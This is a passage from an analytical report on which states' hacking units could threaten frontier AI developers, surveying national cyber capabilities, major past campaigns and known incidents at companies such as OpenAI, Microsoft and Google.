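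Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, set out Beijing's concerns about AI in September 2026 in a journal of the national internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he listed six major risks, beginning with threats to the political system. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and wrote that some countries and organisations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he also described the danger of large-scale espionage by foreign intelligence agencies. According to an AFP report in Shorouk News, *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, Chen wrote that foreign services were already using AI to gather important state data and confidential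 business documents.

However, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and these press accounts describe no specific attack. His article is therefore evidence of what worries Beijing rather than of anything American services have done. Chen also had a stake in the issue. He was calling for tighter party control over AI, and his article appeared less than two weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. He did not discuss China's own use of AI in hacking. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by Infobae, thinks Beijing was treating the talks on AI safety as a matter of rivalry.

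The article does fit a pattern of official concern. In April 2026 Chen had already described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). In July China's industry ministry announced that it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026).

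Dima also describes an incident relevant to the argument about easier routes. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of passing its users' requests on to Claude, and said these included Chinese military surveillance images and confidential information from Chinese technology companies. If the accusation is true, sensitive Chinese material reached an American company without anyone stealing it.

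These points undermine the habit of treating "state attacker" and "China" as nearly the same thing, but they don't refute the claim that top state units are the main threat. If American and allied units are as good as their reputation, that claim applies to Chinese developers at least as strongly as to American ones.

### A developer's own government

An AI developer's own government may be the one best placed to break into it, and RAND warns that it mostly assumed a foreign thief when it defined its security levels.

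Unlike a foreign service, which has to work secretly and often from a distance, a domestic one may be able to call on the police, tap local networks, pressure employees who live in the country, or send in inspectors. The usual deterrents are also weaker, because the developer can hardly ask its government to expose and punish an operation it ordered itself.

Chinese developers clearly face a version of this problem, since Chinese law already requires public AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch, as Martin notes. American developers may come to face it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the strongest protections may be impossible without government help, and an agency that ran the regular tests Aschenbrenner proposed would learn where a developer's defences were weakest.

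A government has less need to steal from a company it can buy from or give orders to. Whether a developer should count its own government as a threat depends on what it fears. If it mainly fears that a hostile army will get its model, its government is an ally, but if it fears that any government could take the model and use it without restraint, its own is one of the main threats.

### Where the views part

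Much of the disagreement comes down to five points:

- **Who is able.** The views differ less over whether top state units exist than over which countries have them. If the United States and several allies have units as good as China's or better, the usual list of attackers is badly incomplete.
- **What has happened.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. People who think the best operations stay secret will make little of this. People who expect losses through insiders and distillation can point to public accusations of both.
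- **What is worth taking.** A state that wants to use a finished model needs the weights, and will probably have to break in to get them. A state that wants to build its own models may get further with a few well-informed engineers.
- **Whether defences hold.** Brundage thinks that developers could protect their best weights at a bearable cost, but that protecting most of their algorithmic secrets would cost too much. If he is right, better security would push attackers away from data centres and towards people. If no affordable defence can stop a top state unit, developers that guard only against insiders and criminals will stay exposed.
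- **What competition does.** A government might never spend a top-priority operation on a commercial product that will be out of date in a year. It might well do so if it came to believe that the same product would decide a war.

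## Which states have the most capable hacking units

The United States probably has the most capable hacking units. China and Russia each seem to have at least one that could mount a top-priority (OC5) operation, and Britain and Israel probably belong in the same group despite being much smaller. North Korea and Iran rank lower, though North Korea threatens technology firms in ways that don't depend on stealth. No published assessment establishes this order, because none measures how well a service performs at full effort.

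### What outsiders have to go on

Publicly exposed operations are the most direct evidence of a state's hacking capability. They show the least a service could do at the time but seldom the most, because hackers usually choose the simplest method that will work. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) concludes that nobody can measure the technical complexity of attacks from public information. It adds that even a good measure would not settle how capable an attacker is, since spying, spreading disinformation and stealing intellectual property may require different levels of complexity.

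Budgets are hard to compare. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. The Pentagon's figure for 2020 was $3.7 billion, excluding a further $2.6 billion for training. But the North Korean figure relies on outsiders' guesses rather than a published budget like the American one, and a dollar buys far more of a programmer's time in North Korea than in the United States.

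Counts of zero-days are also a weak measure of skill, because they include only flaws that somebody caught an attacker using. A service that hid its work perfectly would score zero. Google's threat-intelligence group counted 75 zero-days that attackers used in 2024 and linked five each to Chinese and North Korean state groups, but few specialists would conclude that the two countries are equally skilled. How long an intruder stays hidden is a better sign of skill, but outsiders know this only for intruders who were eventually found.

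Leaks from inside a service or its contractors avoid some of these problems, but their coverage is uneven. They have exposed some of the NSA's most advanced work, but mainly lower-budget work from China. The public therefore knows more about what the best American hackers can do than about what the best Chinese or Russian ones can do.

### Two rankings and what they measure

IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assesses 15 countries. (IISS is the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank based in London.) According to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021), its analysts made qualitative judgements in seven categories:

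- strategy and doctrine;
- governance, command and control;
- core cyber-intelligence capability;
- cyber empowerment and dependence, meaning how much the country gains from digital technology and how much it relies on it;
- cyber security and resilience;
- global leadership in cyberspace affairs;
- offensive cyber capability.

They then sorted the countries into three tiers. Only the United States made the top tier, which required world-leading strengths in every category. Seven countries with world-leading strengths in some categories made the second tier: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, France, Israel and Russia. The other seven, including Iran and North Korea, had significant weaknesses and were placed in the third tier.

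This report's reception worried Beecroft, who quotes a *Financial Times* headline putting China "at least a decade behind the U.S." The reasons for China's grade support that caution. Breaking Defense quotes IISS's view that China's core cyber defences were weak and its plans for protecting infrastructure were at an early stage. South China Morning Post's *US remains the world’s dominant power in cyberspace* adds that IISS thought China less mature than the United States and its allies at analysing intelligence and passing it on. Poor defences at home don't stop a country's hackers from breaking into an American company. Weak analysis might matter more, since a service that steals a huge archive still has to find the useful parts and get them to the right engineers.

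Harvard's Belfer Center publishes the other well-known ranking, the National Cyber Power Index. The 2022 edition scores 30 countries on eight objectives, which include foreign espionage and destroying an enemy's infrastructure, but also domestic surveillance, making money and shaping international technical standards. For each objective, Voo and colleagues combine a score for intent, based on strategies, rhetoric and attributed operations, with a score for capability, based on 29 indicators. A country can therefore rise in the ranking by pursuing more objectives with more determination, even if its hackers haven't improved.

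| Country | IISS tier, 2021 | Belfer rank, 2020 | Belfer rank, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Russia | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Britain | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Iran | 3 | 22 | 10 |
| North Korea | 3 | Outside the top ten | 14 |
| Israel | 2 | Outside the top ten | 19 |

Vietnam climbed from 20th to 8th in the index because its rank for intent rose from 16th to 3rd, while its capability stayed level. It finished 11 places above Israel, but hardly anyone in the field would conclude from this that its hackers are better. Voo and colleagues warn that the index will underrate secretive countries, likely including China, Israel, Iran and North Korea. They also acknowledge experts' criticism that the 2020 edition gave a crude attack the same credit as a highly sophisticated one.

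Both rankings are old. IISS's second volume, from 2023, covered ten more countries but did not regrade the original fifteen, and the 2022 index seems to be Belfer's latest. Both rankings put the United States first and China and Russia near the top, but neither helps much in judging which states could breach a well-guarded AI developer.

The best public source on how states currently rank is the American intelligence agencies' annual report to Congress. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks, describes Russia as a persistent and advanced threat, and credits both with "premier cyber attack capabilities". The previous year's report also put China first, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. These reports rank threats to the United States, so they omit American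 and allied services. "Most active" describes the amount of hacking rather than its quality.

The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the 2026 report understates cyber risks, and BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) points out that the report never mentions Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, the two best-known recent Chinese campaigns. The omission is probably a choice about what to publish, since American agencies had already described both campaigns in detail.

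### The United States and its partners

The NSA's hacking arm, Computer Network Operations (long called Tailored Access Operations), collects foreign intelligence. US Cyber Command, a military organisation that shares a headquarters with the NSA, conducts attacks and defends military networks. IISS thought American offensive capability was probably more developed than any other country's, though "its full potential remains largely undemonstrated" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

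The most famous demonstration of American hacking capability is Stuxnet, a program designed to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. A security company in Belarus found it in 2010. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. It could spread on portable drives, which let it reach control systems that had no internet connection. It used four zero-days, when most malicious software used none, and carried digital signatures made with keys stolen from two companies in Taiwan. In 2012 the *New York Times*, relying largely on unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built it together, which the US government has never officially acknowledged.

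Stuxnet is probably the closest thing in the public record to an OC5 operation. Its makers needed centrifuge engineers as well as hackers, and presumably had centrifuges to practise on. But they lost control of it, and it spread to tens of thousands of computers outside the plant it targeted, which is how researchers found it.

Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures showed the scale of the NSA's work. The *Washington Post* report that gave the figure of 231 operations also described plans to place millions of "implants", the hidden software or hardware that gives a spy lasting access, and a budget of $25.1 million for buying software flaws from private sellers. Other documents described staff intercepting network equipment in transit and altering it before delivery. A state may tamper with an AI developer's machines in the same way before the developer unpacks them.

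In 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky described a hacking group it called the Equation Group. Kaspersky had found more than 500 victims in at least 30 countries, and thought the group had been active since at least 2001. One of the group's tools rewrote the built-in software of hard drives, which let it survive even if the owner erased the disk and reinstalled everything. Two of Stuxnet's zero-days had appeared earlier in Equation Group tools. Kaspersky named no country, but most analysts believe the group is the NSA's hacking arm.

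The evidence linking the Equation Group to the NSA became much stronger in August 2016, when someone calling themselves the Shadow Brokers began to publish the group's tools. The Intercept found that an identifying code in one of them also appeared in an unpublished document leaked by Edward Snowden. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a Windows flaw Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Within weeks North Korean hackers had used it in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers then used it in NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

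These disclosures confirm that the NSA held a stock of serious flaws for its own use, and show that even the most capable service in the world could not keep its tools secret. The security firm Symantec later found that a group linked to China had been using versions of Equation Group tools months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The group may have captured the tools during an American attack.

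American intelligence agencies mostly spy on foreign governments, militaries and suspected terrorists, but they also spy on companies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA broke into the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. US officials usually decline to discuss particular operations, but they say that their agencies don't steal trade secrets to help American firms. That restriction would offer little protection to a Chinese AI developer whose models the Chinese army uses, because the NSA could regard the developer as an ordinary military target.

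Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, works closely with the NSA. IISS rates GCHQ highly because of Britain's record of detecting and disrupting hackers and because of "many hints" in the Snowden documents about the agency's sophistication and reach. It also judges that Britain has kept a world-leading ability in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Some of the Snowden documents describe how GCHQ got into Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, by targeting its engineers. Engineers at an AI developer would be natural targets too, because they also have the access a spy needs.

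In 2020 Britain announced a National Cyber Force, which combines hackers from GCHQ, the armed forces and the foreign intelligence service MI6 under one commander. IISS knew of nothing comparable elsewhere. It thinks Britain created the force partly for efficiency, because it can't match American or Chinese spending. The government openly says it has offensive capabilities but normally neither confirms nor denies individual operations. Nothing public indicates that GCHQ has targeted an AI developer. Britain could want advance knowledge of Chinese models, though it may get much of that from the United States.

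Israel's equivalent is Unit 8200, which The Jerusalem Post's *Secretive cyber warfare* describes as the largest single unit in the Israeli military. *Unit 8200* (2019), a study from ETH Zurich, traces it to an intelligence unit that existed before Israel's independence. Apart from Stuxnet, the best evidence of Israeli skill is a breach of Kaspersky, a cybersecurity company. In 2015 the company found intruders in its network who had used several zero-days and kept their software almost entirely in memory, leaving little on disk for investigators to find. The *New York Times* later reported that the intruders were Israeli.

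Israel mainly spies on Iran, its neighbours and armed groups in the region, and rarely comments on its operations. Its interest in frontier developers is hard to judge. It has a large technology industry and good relations with American suppliers, so buying access would usually be easier than stealing it. But suppliers can withdraw that access. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli defence unit after press reports of mass surveillance.

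Several smaller allies are more capable than their size suggests. According to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, Dutch intelligence got into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014 and used a hacked security camera to watch its members arrive for work. The 2021 IISS ranking did not cover the Netherlands. A list of only the largest powers would therefore probably leave out some capable states.

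### China

The main groups in Chinese state hacking are the military, a civilian intelligence service called the Ministry of State Security (MSS), and private contractors who work for either of them or for the police. IISS's *Great Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022) dates China's use of offensive methods against political opponents abroad to as early as 2012. China's cyber espionage began earlier, and for years Western investigators thought much of it careless and easy to detect.

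In April 2024 China's military abolished its Strategic Support Force and replaced it with three forces. Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) describes them as answering directly to the Central Military Commission, the top military body. Costello's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) reconstructs the one responsible for hacking from procurement documents, thousands of recruitment notices and other open sources. This force has five regional bases that gather technical intelligence for the military commands in their areas. A separate Cyberspace Operations Base, headquartered in Beijing, oversees offensive work nationwide.

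Before these reforms, which began around 2016, several branches of the military separately searched for software flaws, built tools and acquired servers. Costello argues that they can now share the results, which makes each operation cheaper and more effective. Military hackers were once known for "smash and grab" theft and for taking private work on the side. Costello thinks the new structure is a likely reason they have become more disciplined and technically sophisticated. The documents are better evidence of how the units are organised than of why the hackers improved, since they could have improved through practice alone.

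Costello also reports that after the reforms, military hackers shifted from commercial theft to intelligence targets and preparations for war. This makes the MSS more likely than the military to steal from an AI company. American prosecutors have repeatedly linked the MSS to theft from businesses. In 2018, for example, they charged two men who they said had worked with its Tianjin bureau to break into companies that manage other firms' computers, and through them into those firms. But the military would have its own reasons to want a model that could plan operations or find software flaws, so this division of labour may not hold for AI.

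Contractors do much of China's state hacking. In February 2024 someone published more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked for the police, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the army. The files included contracts, price lists, product manuals and staff conversations. Local offices of these agencies bought stolen data, access to particular accounts, or hacking tools to use themselves. According to a US indictment of March 2025, i-Soon dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, and charged them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

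Prosecutors say that the government ordered some of these intrusions, and that i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative, stealing data first and looking for a buyer afterwards. A contractor could therefore target an AI developer without anyone in Beijing deciding on it, because it expected a provincial office to buy the data.

The files also show the limits of such companies. Staff complained about low pay and lost bids. The $75,000 that i-Soon charged for an inbox is closer in scale to the budget RAND assumes for a lone professional (OC2) than to the $10 million it assumes for a standard state operation (OC4), though i-Soon's own costs may have been lower. The leak is good evidence of how China buys ordinary hacking, but it reveals little about the country's best hacking.

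The number of Chinese hackers is much less certain than some accounts suggest. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a congressional committee while asking for money that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to one, even if all those staff worked only on China. RAND says he implied a workforce of more than 175,000, a figure that seems to come from multiplying 50 by about 3,500 FBI employees. Wray did not explain whom he counted as a hacker, so the total could include contractors, police, students or defenders. The total also matters less than it seems to, because even RAND's OC5 operation needs only about 1,000 people, and most members of a very large workforce would never work on one.

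China can also learn about software flaws without hacking, because since 2021 its rules have required technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found that the system shares these reports with the MSS. Chinese hackers could therefore learn about flaws before users can install a fix, although nobody outside the government knows how often they use the reports.

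Volt Typhoon is the best evidence that China's hackers are patient. Microsoft described the group in May 2023, and American agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, many of which held few secrets worth stealing. The agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. The intruders mostly used tools already on the victims' computers, so their activity looked like ordinary administration. Costello treats attacks on American infrastructure as military work, though the public advisories attribute Volt Typhoon only to the Chinese state.

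Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and some of the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI later said the campaign had affected more than 80 countries. This kind of access can reveal who talks to whom and which suspected spies a government is watching. It might also expose the calls and text messages of an AI developer's staff without the hackers having to break into the developer's own systems.

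Neither campaign shows China's best technical work. The August 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon reported that the intruders had been very successful at exploiting publicly known flaws, and that investigators had seen no zero-days. The intruders succeeded partly because telecommunications companies run a lot of old equipment and had not patched it. A frontier developer with better-maintained systems would be harder to break into this way, but it still depends on those companies.

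China has a clear interest in AI developers. The U.S. Intelligence Community writes that China aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. China is both a technological competitor and a military rival of the United States, and it has its own chips, data centres and engineers to use what it steals, although export controls limit its supply of the best chips.

China's government denies all of this. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* quotes a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, who says China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities in accordance with the law". A Chinese government centre has published reports claiming that the United States made up Volt Typhoon. But in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the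 infrastructure attacks at a private meeting in December 2024. In October 2025 the MSS in turn accused the NSA of a long hacking campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time.

### Russia

Russia's three main services hack in different ways. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, specialises in quiet espionage against governments, diplomats, research institutes and the technology companies that supply them. The GRU, the military intelligence service, also spies but is better known for sabotage and political interference. The FSB, mainly a domestic security service, conducts some of the longest-running espionage operations. In 2023 the US government disrupted Snake, an FSB tool that had been in use for almost 20 years and had infected computers in more than 50 countries.

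The GRU's hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and released NotPetya in 2017, according to a US indictment of six of its officers. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. These attacks took considerable skill, but the GRU accepted, or perhaps wanted, a level of attention that would ruin a theft of model weights.

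The SVR's break-in through SolarWinds is a better guide to how a patient service might approach a frontier developer. SolarWinds, a Texan company, sold Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion needs wide access to do this, and customers trust its updates. The SVR could therefore break into SolarWinds to reach thousands of customers that were more careful about security.

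The intruders were inside SolarWinds's network by September 2019. That autumn they made a harmless change to the company's Orion software, apparently to see whether anyone would notice, and in early 2020 they added a backdoor. From March, SolarWinds unknowingly distributed the backdoor in digitally signed updates. It stayed dormant for up to two weeks, then disguised its communications as normal Orion traffic.

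About 18,000 customers installed an affected update, but the intruders went on to exploit only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House. Each further intrusion would have raised the risk of being caught, so this restraint probably delayed their discovery by several months. The security firm FireEye, itself a victim, exposed the campaign in December 2020 after noticing that someone had stolen its tools.

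Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company's analysis suggested that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds operation. If he was right, it would match RAND's description of an OC5 operation almost exactly. But Microsoft was one of the victims, so it had reason to describe the intruders as formidable, and nobody has published evidence for the figure. The operation clearly shows planning, discipline and care, but a much smaller team could have managed that.

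Russian skill may also be uneven, though Russia still managed to carry out the SolarWinds hack. IISS thought in 2021 that Russia had not prioritized the precise, high-end capabilities needed for a major war, according to Breaking Defense. IISS also doubted that the Russian economy could support the country's plans for a stronger digital industry.

A frontier model would be less useful to Russia than to China, because Russia has fewer advanced chips to run copies or train a successor. Russia could still want to find out what American models can do for the American military, or to damage a developer's systems. As developers sell more to governments, they also become more like the technology suppliers that the SVR already targets. Russia denied responsibility for SolarWinds from the first reports, when its embassy in Washington said that Russia "does not conduct offensive operations in the cyber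 domain", and denied it again when the United States blamed the SVR in April 2021.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran usually rank below the others in stealth because victims quickly notice their best-known operations, such as stealing from banks and erasing companies' computers. Their aims partly explain this, since thieves who have already moved the money may not care about discovery, and a government that wants revenge may want everyone to know. Both states also have fewer resources for developing tools and keeping hidden access for years.

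In 2021 IISS called North Korea's techniques "relatively basic" and thought the country lacked the capability for sustained or sophisticated operations, according to Breaking Defense. A retired South Korean general, In-Bum Chun, disagreed and called the country a "cyber superpower". The U.S. Intelligence Community now describes the North Korean programme as "sophisticated and agile". The hackers have had several more years of practice, but the assessments also use different standards. IISS was rating the whole country's digital strength, and North Korea could rate poorly on that because it has almost no internet at home, even if its hackers are very good at theft.

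Most of North Korea's state hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency. They tried to steal almost $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 and got away with $81 million. In February 2025, according to the FBI, they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, after tampering with a supplier's software. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that North Korean financial crime brings in at least $1 billion a year. New Kerala's *US Intel Warns* quotes the agencies' estimate that North Korea "probably stole $2 billion" in cryptocurrency in 2025. The higher figure is plausible because the Bybit theft alone accounts for most of it.

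The country also places workers in foreign technology companies. They apply for remote jobs under false identities, often with helpers in the United States who keep the employer's laptops running at a U.S. address. Most seem to want the salary, which goes largely to the regime, but they can also use their employee accounts to steal files or let a hacker in. The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that this growing use of insiders threatens even targets with stronger defences.

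North Korea routinely carries out an attack that RAND rated as likely infeasible for attackers below OC4. It sends out large numbers of job applications and accepts that many will fail. For an AI developer with remote staff, this may be a more realistic danger than a highly sophisticated intrusion. North Korea would have trouble running a frontier model at scale, but it could ransom stolen files, sell them, or use a model to improve its own thefts. It dismisses foreign accusations of hacking as slander.

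Iranian hackers work mainly for the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence. They usually target dissidents, Israel, Gulf states and the United States, and they have often destroyed data. In 2012, an attack that American officials blamed on Iran erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that Iran has succeeded mostly against poorly defended targets and weaker opponents, such as Albania, and that it struggled to respond to Israeli cyberattacks during the 12-day war between the two countries in 2025.

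Weaker hackers can still do serious harm. In March 2026 a group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of data, a claim the U.S. Intelligence Community repeats without confirming. Iran has shown little specific interest in AI developers, but it could attack one for being a prominent American company, particularly during a war. Its government generally denies involvement in such attacks and presents Iran as a victim of hacking, as it was in the Stuxnet attack.

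### Skill and motive compared

Some of the most skilled states have less reason than others to steal from American AI developers. The United States and Britain can buy or request much of what they want from these companies. Russia has the skill but would gain less from a stolen model. China is the only rival of the United States that clearly combines highly capable hackers, a strong motive and the means to use what it steals, so American developers have good reason to consider it their main threat. A Chinese developer would have equally good reason to see the United States that way.

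The ratings below are judgements based on the public record rather than measurements. The skill ratings describe a service's best work, and the motive ratings describe its motive to steal secrets from frontier developers in general.

| State | Skill | Main evidence of skill | Motive | Likely interest in AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Highest | Stuxnet (reported), Equation Group tools, Snowden documents | Strong towards Chinese developers, weak towards its own | Chinese models with military uses, unpublished research and plans |
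| Britain | Very high | Snowden documents, Belgacom | Moderate towards Chinese developers | Early knowledge of rivals' capabilities |
| Israel | Very high | Stuxnet (reported), the intrusion at Kaspersky (reported) | Uncertain | Military and surveillance uses, especially if suppliers withdraw |
| China | Very high, but uneven | Volt Typhoon for patience, Salt Typhoon for reach | Strong towards American developers | Weights, methods and plans that could help it take the lead |
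| Russia | Very high, but uneven | SolarWinds, Snake, NotPetya | Moderate | Knowledge of American military uses, and possibly sabotage |
| North Korea | High at theft and placing workers, lower at long-term stealth | Bybit, false remote employees | Moderate and mainly financial | Wages, ransom, files to sell and tools for further theft |
| Iran | Moderate | Saudi Aramco, Albania | Weak, but could rise in a conflict | Disruption or revenge more than theft |

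## What has been done to AI developers so far

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier developer's closed weights. The known cases are a few break-ins, the prosecution of one Google engineer, and a very large amount of copying by Chinese companies through customer accounts. The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email is the only break-in at a developer that clearly involved a state hacking unit, and no public evidence suggests the hackers were after AI.

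### Break-ins and attempts

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* report carried by The Star, cites two unnamed people who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The hacker therefore got algorithmic insights, and perhaps some strategic information, but no weights.

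OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state. They may well have been right, since nothing public points to a state. But they published no evidence, and investigators with access to classified intelligence had no chance to check the judgement at the time. A company that finds no ties to a government also can't tell whether the hacker had none or hid them.

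After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI said that his concerns did not lead to his later dismissal. If OpenAI's executives were right about the hacker, one person without a government's help had taken the kind of information Aschenbrenner was worried about.

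In 2024, a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter tried to get into OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that an unnamed "credible source" told the company in May that the group was sending malicious emails to some of its staff. The senders posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. Opening the attachment would have given them control of the computer, including the ability to take screenshots and copy files. OpenAI said that its defences stopped the emails before they reached any corporate inbox. The group also wrote to employees' personal addresses, and OpenAI said those attempts failed too but gave less detail about them.

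A state unit's involvement in SweetSpecter is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called the group a "suspected China-based adversary" but did not say that it worked for the Chinese government. The group's earlier targets were political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which would interest a government more than a criminal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) notes that China has repeatedly denied American allegations of this kind.

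The attempt also took little skill. OpenAI found that the same group was asking ChatGPT about publicly known software flaws and for attachment names that email filters wouldn't block. A small criminal team could have done all of this, so the case is poor evidence of what a top state unit would do.

The Microsoft intrusion is much better established. In late November 2023, hackers from Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's SVR, guessed the password of an old test account. They used its permissions to read the email of a small percentage of Microsoft's staff, including senior leaders and members of its security and legal teams. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later. CISA also attributed the intrusion to Midnight Blizzard and said the hackers had taken messages between Microsoft and federal agencies.

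Microsoft develops AI and was then the main supplier of OpenAI's computing power, so a Russian service inside its network could have learned a good deal about AI. But Microsoft said that the hackers had first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. In January it reported no evidence that they had reached its source code or AI systems. In March it said that they had since used information from the emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. It reported no theft of AI models. The method was as simple as SweetSpecter's, which supports the view that a capable service will use an easy way in if it finds one.

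Some of the cases from 2025 and 2026 involve suppliers. In November 2025 a hacker broke into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for programmers, and copied the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said the hacker took no passwords, access keys or conversations. Neither company linked the theft to a state. A list of a developer's customers has little value as a trade secret, but it would help someone write convincing fake emails to them.

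According to CrowdStrike (2026), a North Korean group it calls Stardust Chollima tampered with Axios, a free component that programmers download about 100 million times a week and build into their own software. CrowdStrike thinks this probably exposed millions of downstream users. It does not name any AI developer among them, and the group may have wanted money rather than secrets. Still, AI developers rely on many such components, and a state unit that can tamper with them may get inside a company whose own defences are good.

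In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media cited a security firm that had traced IP addresses used in the attacks to the United States. This is weak evidence of an American operation, because attackers anywhere can rent or hijack American computers. DeepSeek did not say that anyone had stolen its models or methods.

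### CrowdStrike's figures for the technology sector

Few cases at AI developers are known, so people often turn to statistics about technology companies in general. CrowdStrike attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions in that sector between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026 to groups linked to China. It lists five of these groups as targeting technology more than any other industry: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda.

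TechInformed's *CrowdStrike China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* attributes another 22% of these intrusions to North Korea, 14.6% to Iran and 4.9% to Russia. These shares exclude Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that gets its members hired as remote workers, because CrowdStrike thought its huge volume of activity would skew the data.

The exclusion matters a great deal because, according to CrowdStrike, Famous Chollima alone accounted for 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at technology companies, in which a person works inside the network instead of leaving everything to automated software. If both statistics count the same kind of intrusion, including the group would cut China's share to about 31% (58.5% of the remaining 53%) and raise North Korea's to about 59%. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on intrusions in the sector, so on the same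 assumption, groups linked to China carried out at most about 11% of the total.

The percentages may also be based on few cases. The smallest total that would produce all four is 41 intrusions, with 24 Chinese, nine North Korean, six Iranian and two Russian. Larger totals are possible, but if the total was 41, assigning three of the Chinese cases to another country would lower China's share to 51%.

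None of these figures measures attacks on AI developers. CrowdStrike defines the sector to include makers of hardware, chips and software, as well as IT services and consulting firms. In its blog post, CrowdStrike says only that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for Chinese groups, which it infers from China's wish to become technologically self-sufficient. Its examples have little to do with AI. Sunrise Panda targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages, and Murky Panda tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations, most of them American.

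CrowdStrike (2026) was much less careful in its press release, titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". It says there that Chinese groups are stepping up espionage to steal AI that their country can't build fast enough. Neither the release nor the blog post identifies a developer that lost a model or a training method. CrowdStrike sells protection against these groups, and in both documents it invites readers to learn more about its products or intelligence. In a reply to Reuters, the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

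CrowdStrike's figures indicate that Chinese state-linked groups regularly break into technology companies, and it would be surprising if they had deliberately left AI developers alone. The figures don't show how often these groups have tried to break into AI developers or what they got.

### The Google engineer

An employee committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case concerned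 the hardware and software used to train and run large models, rather than the weights of any model.

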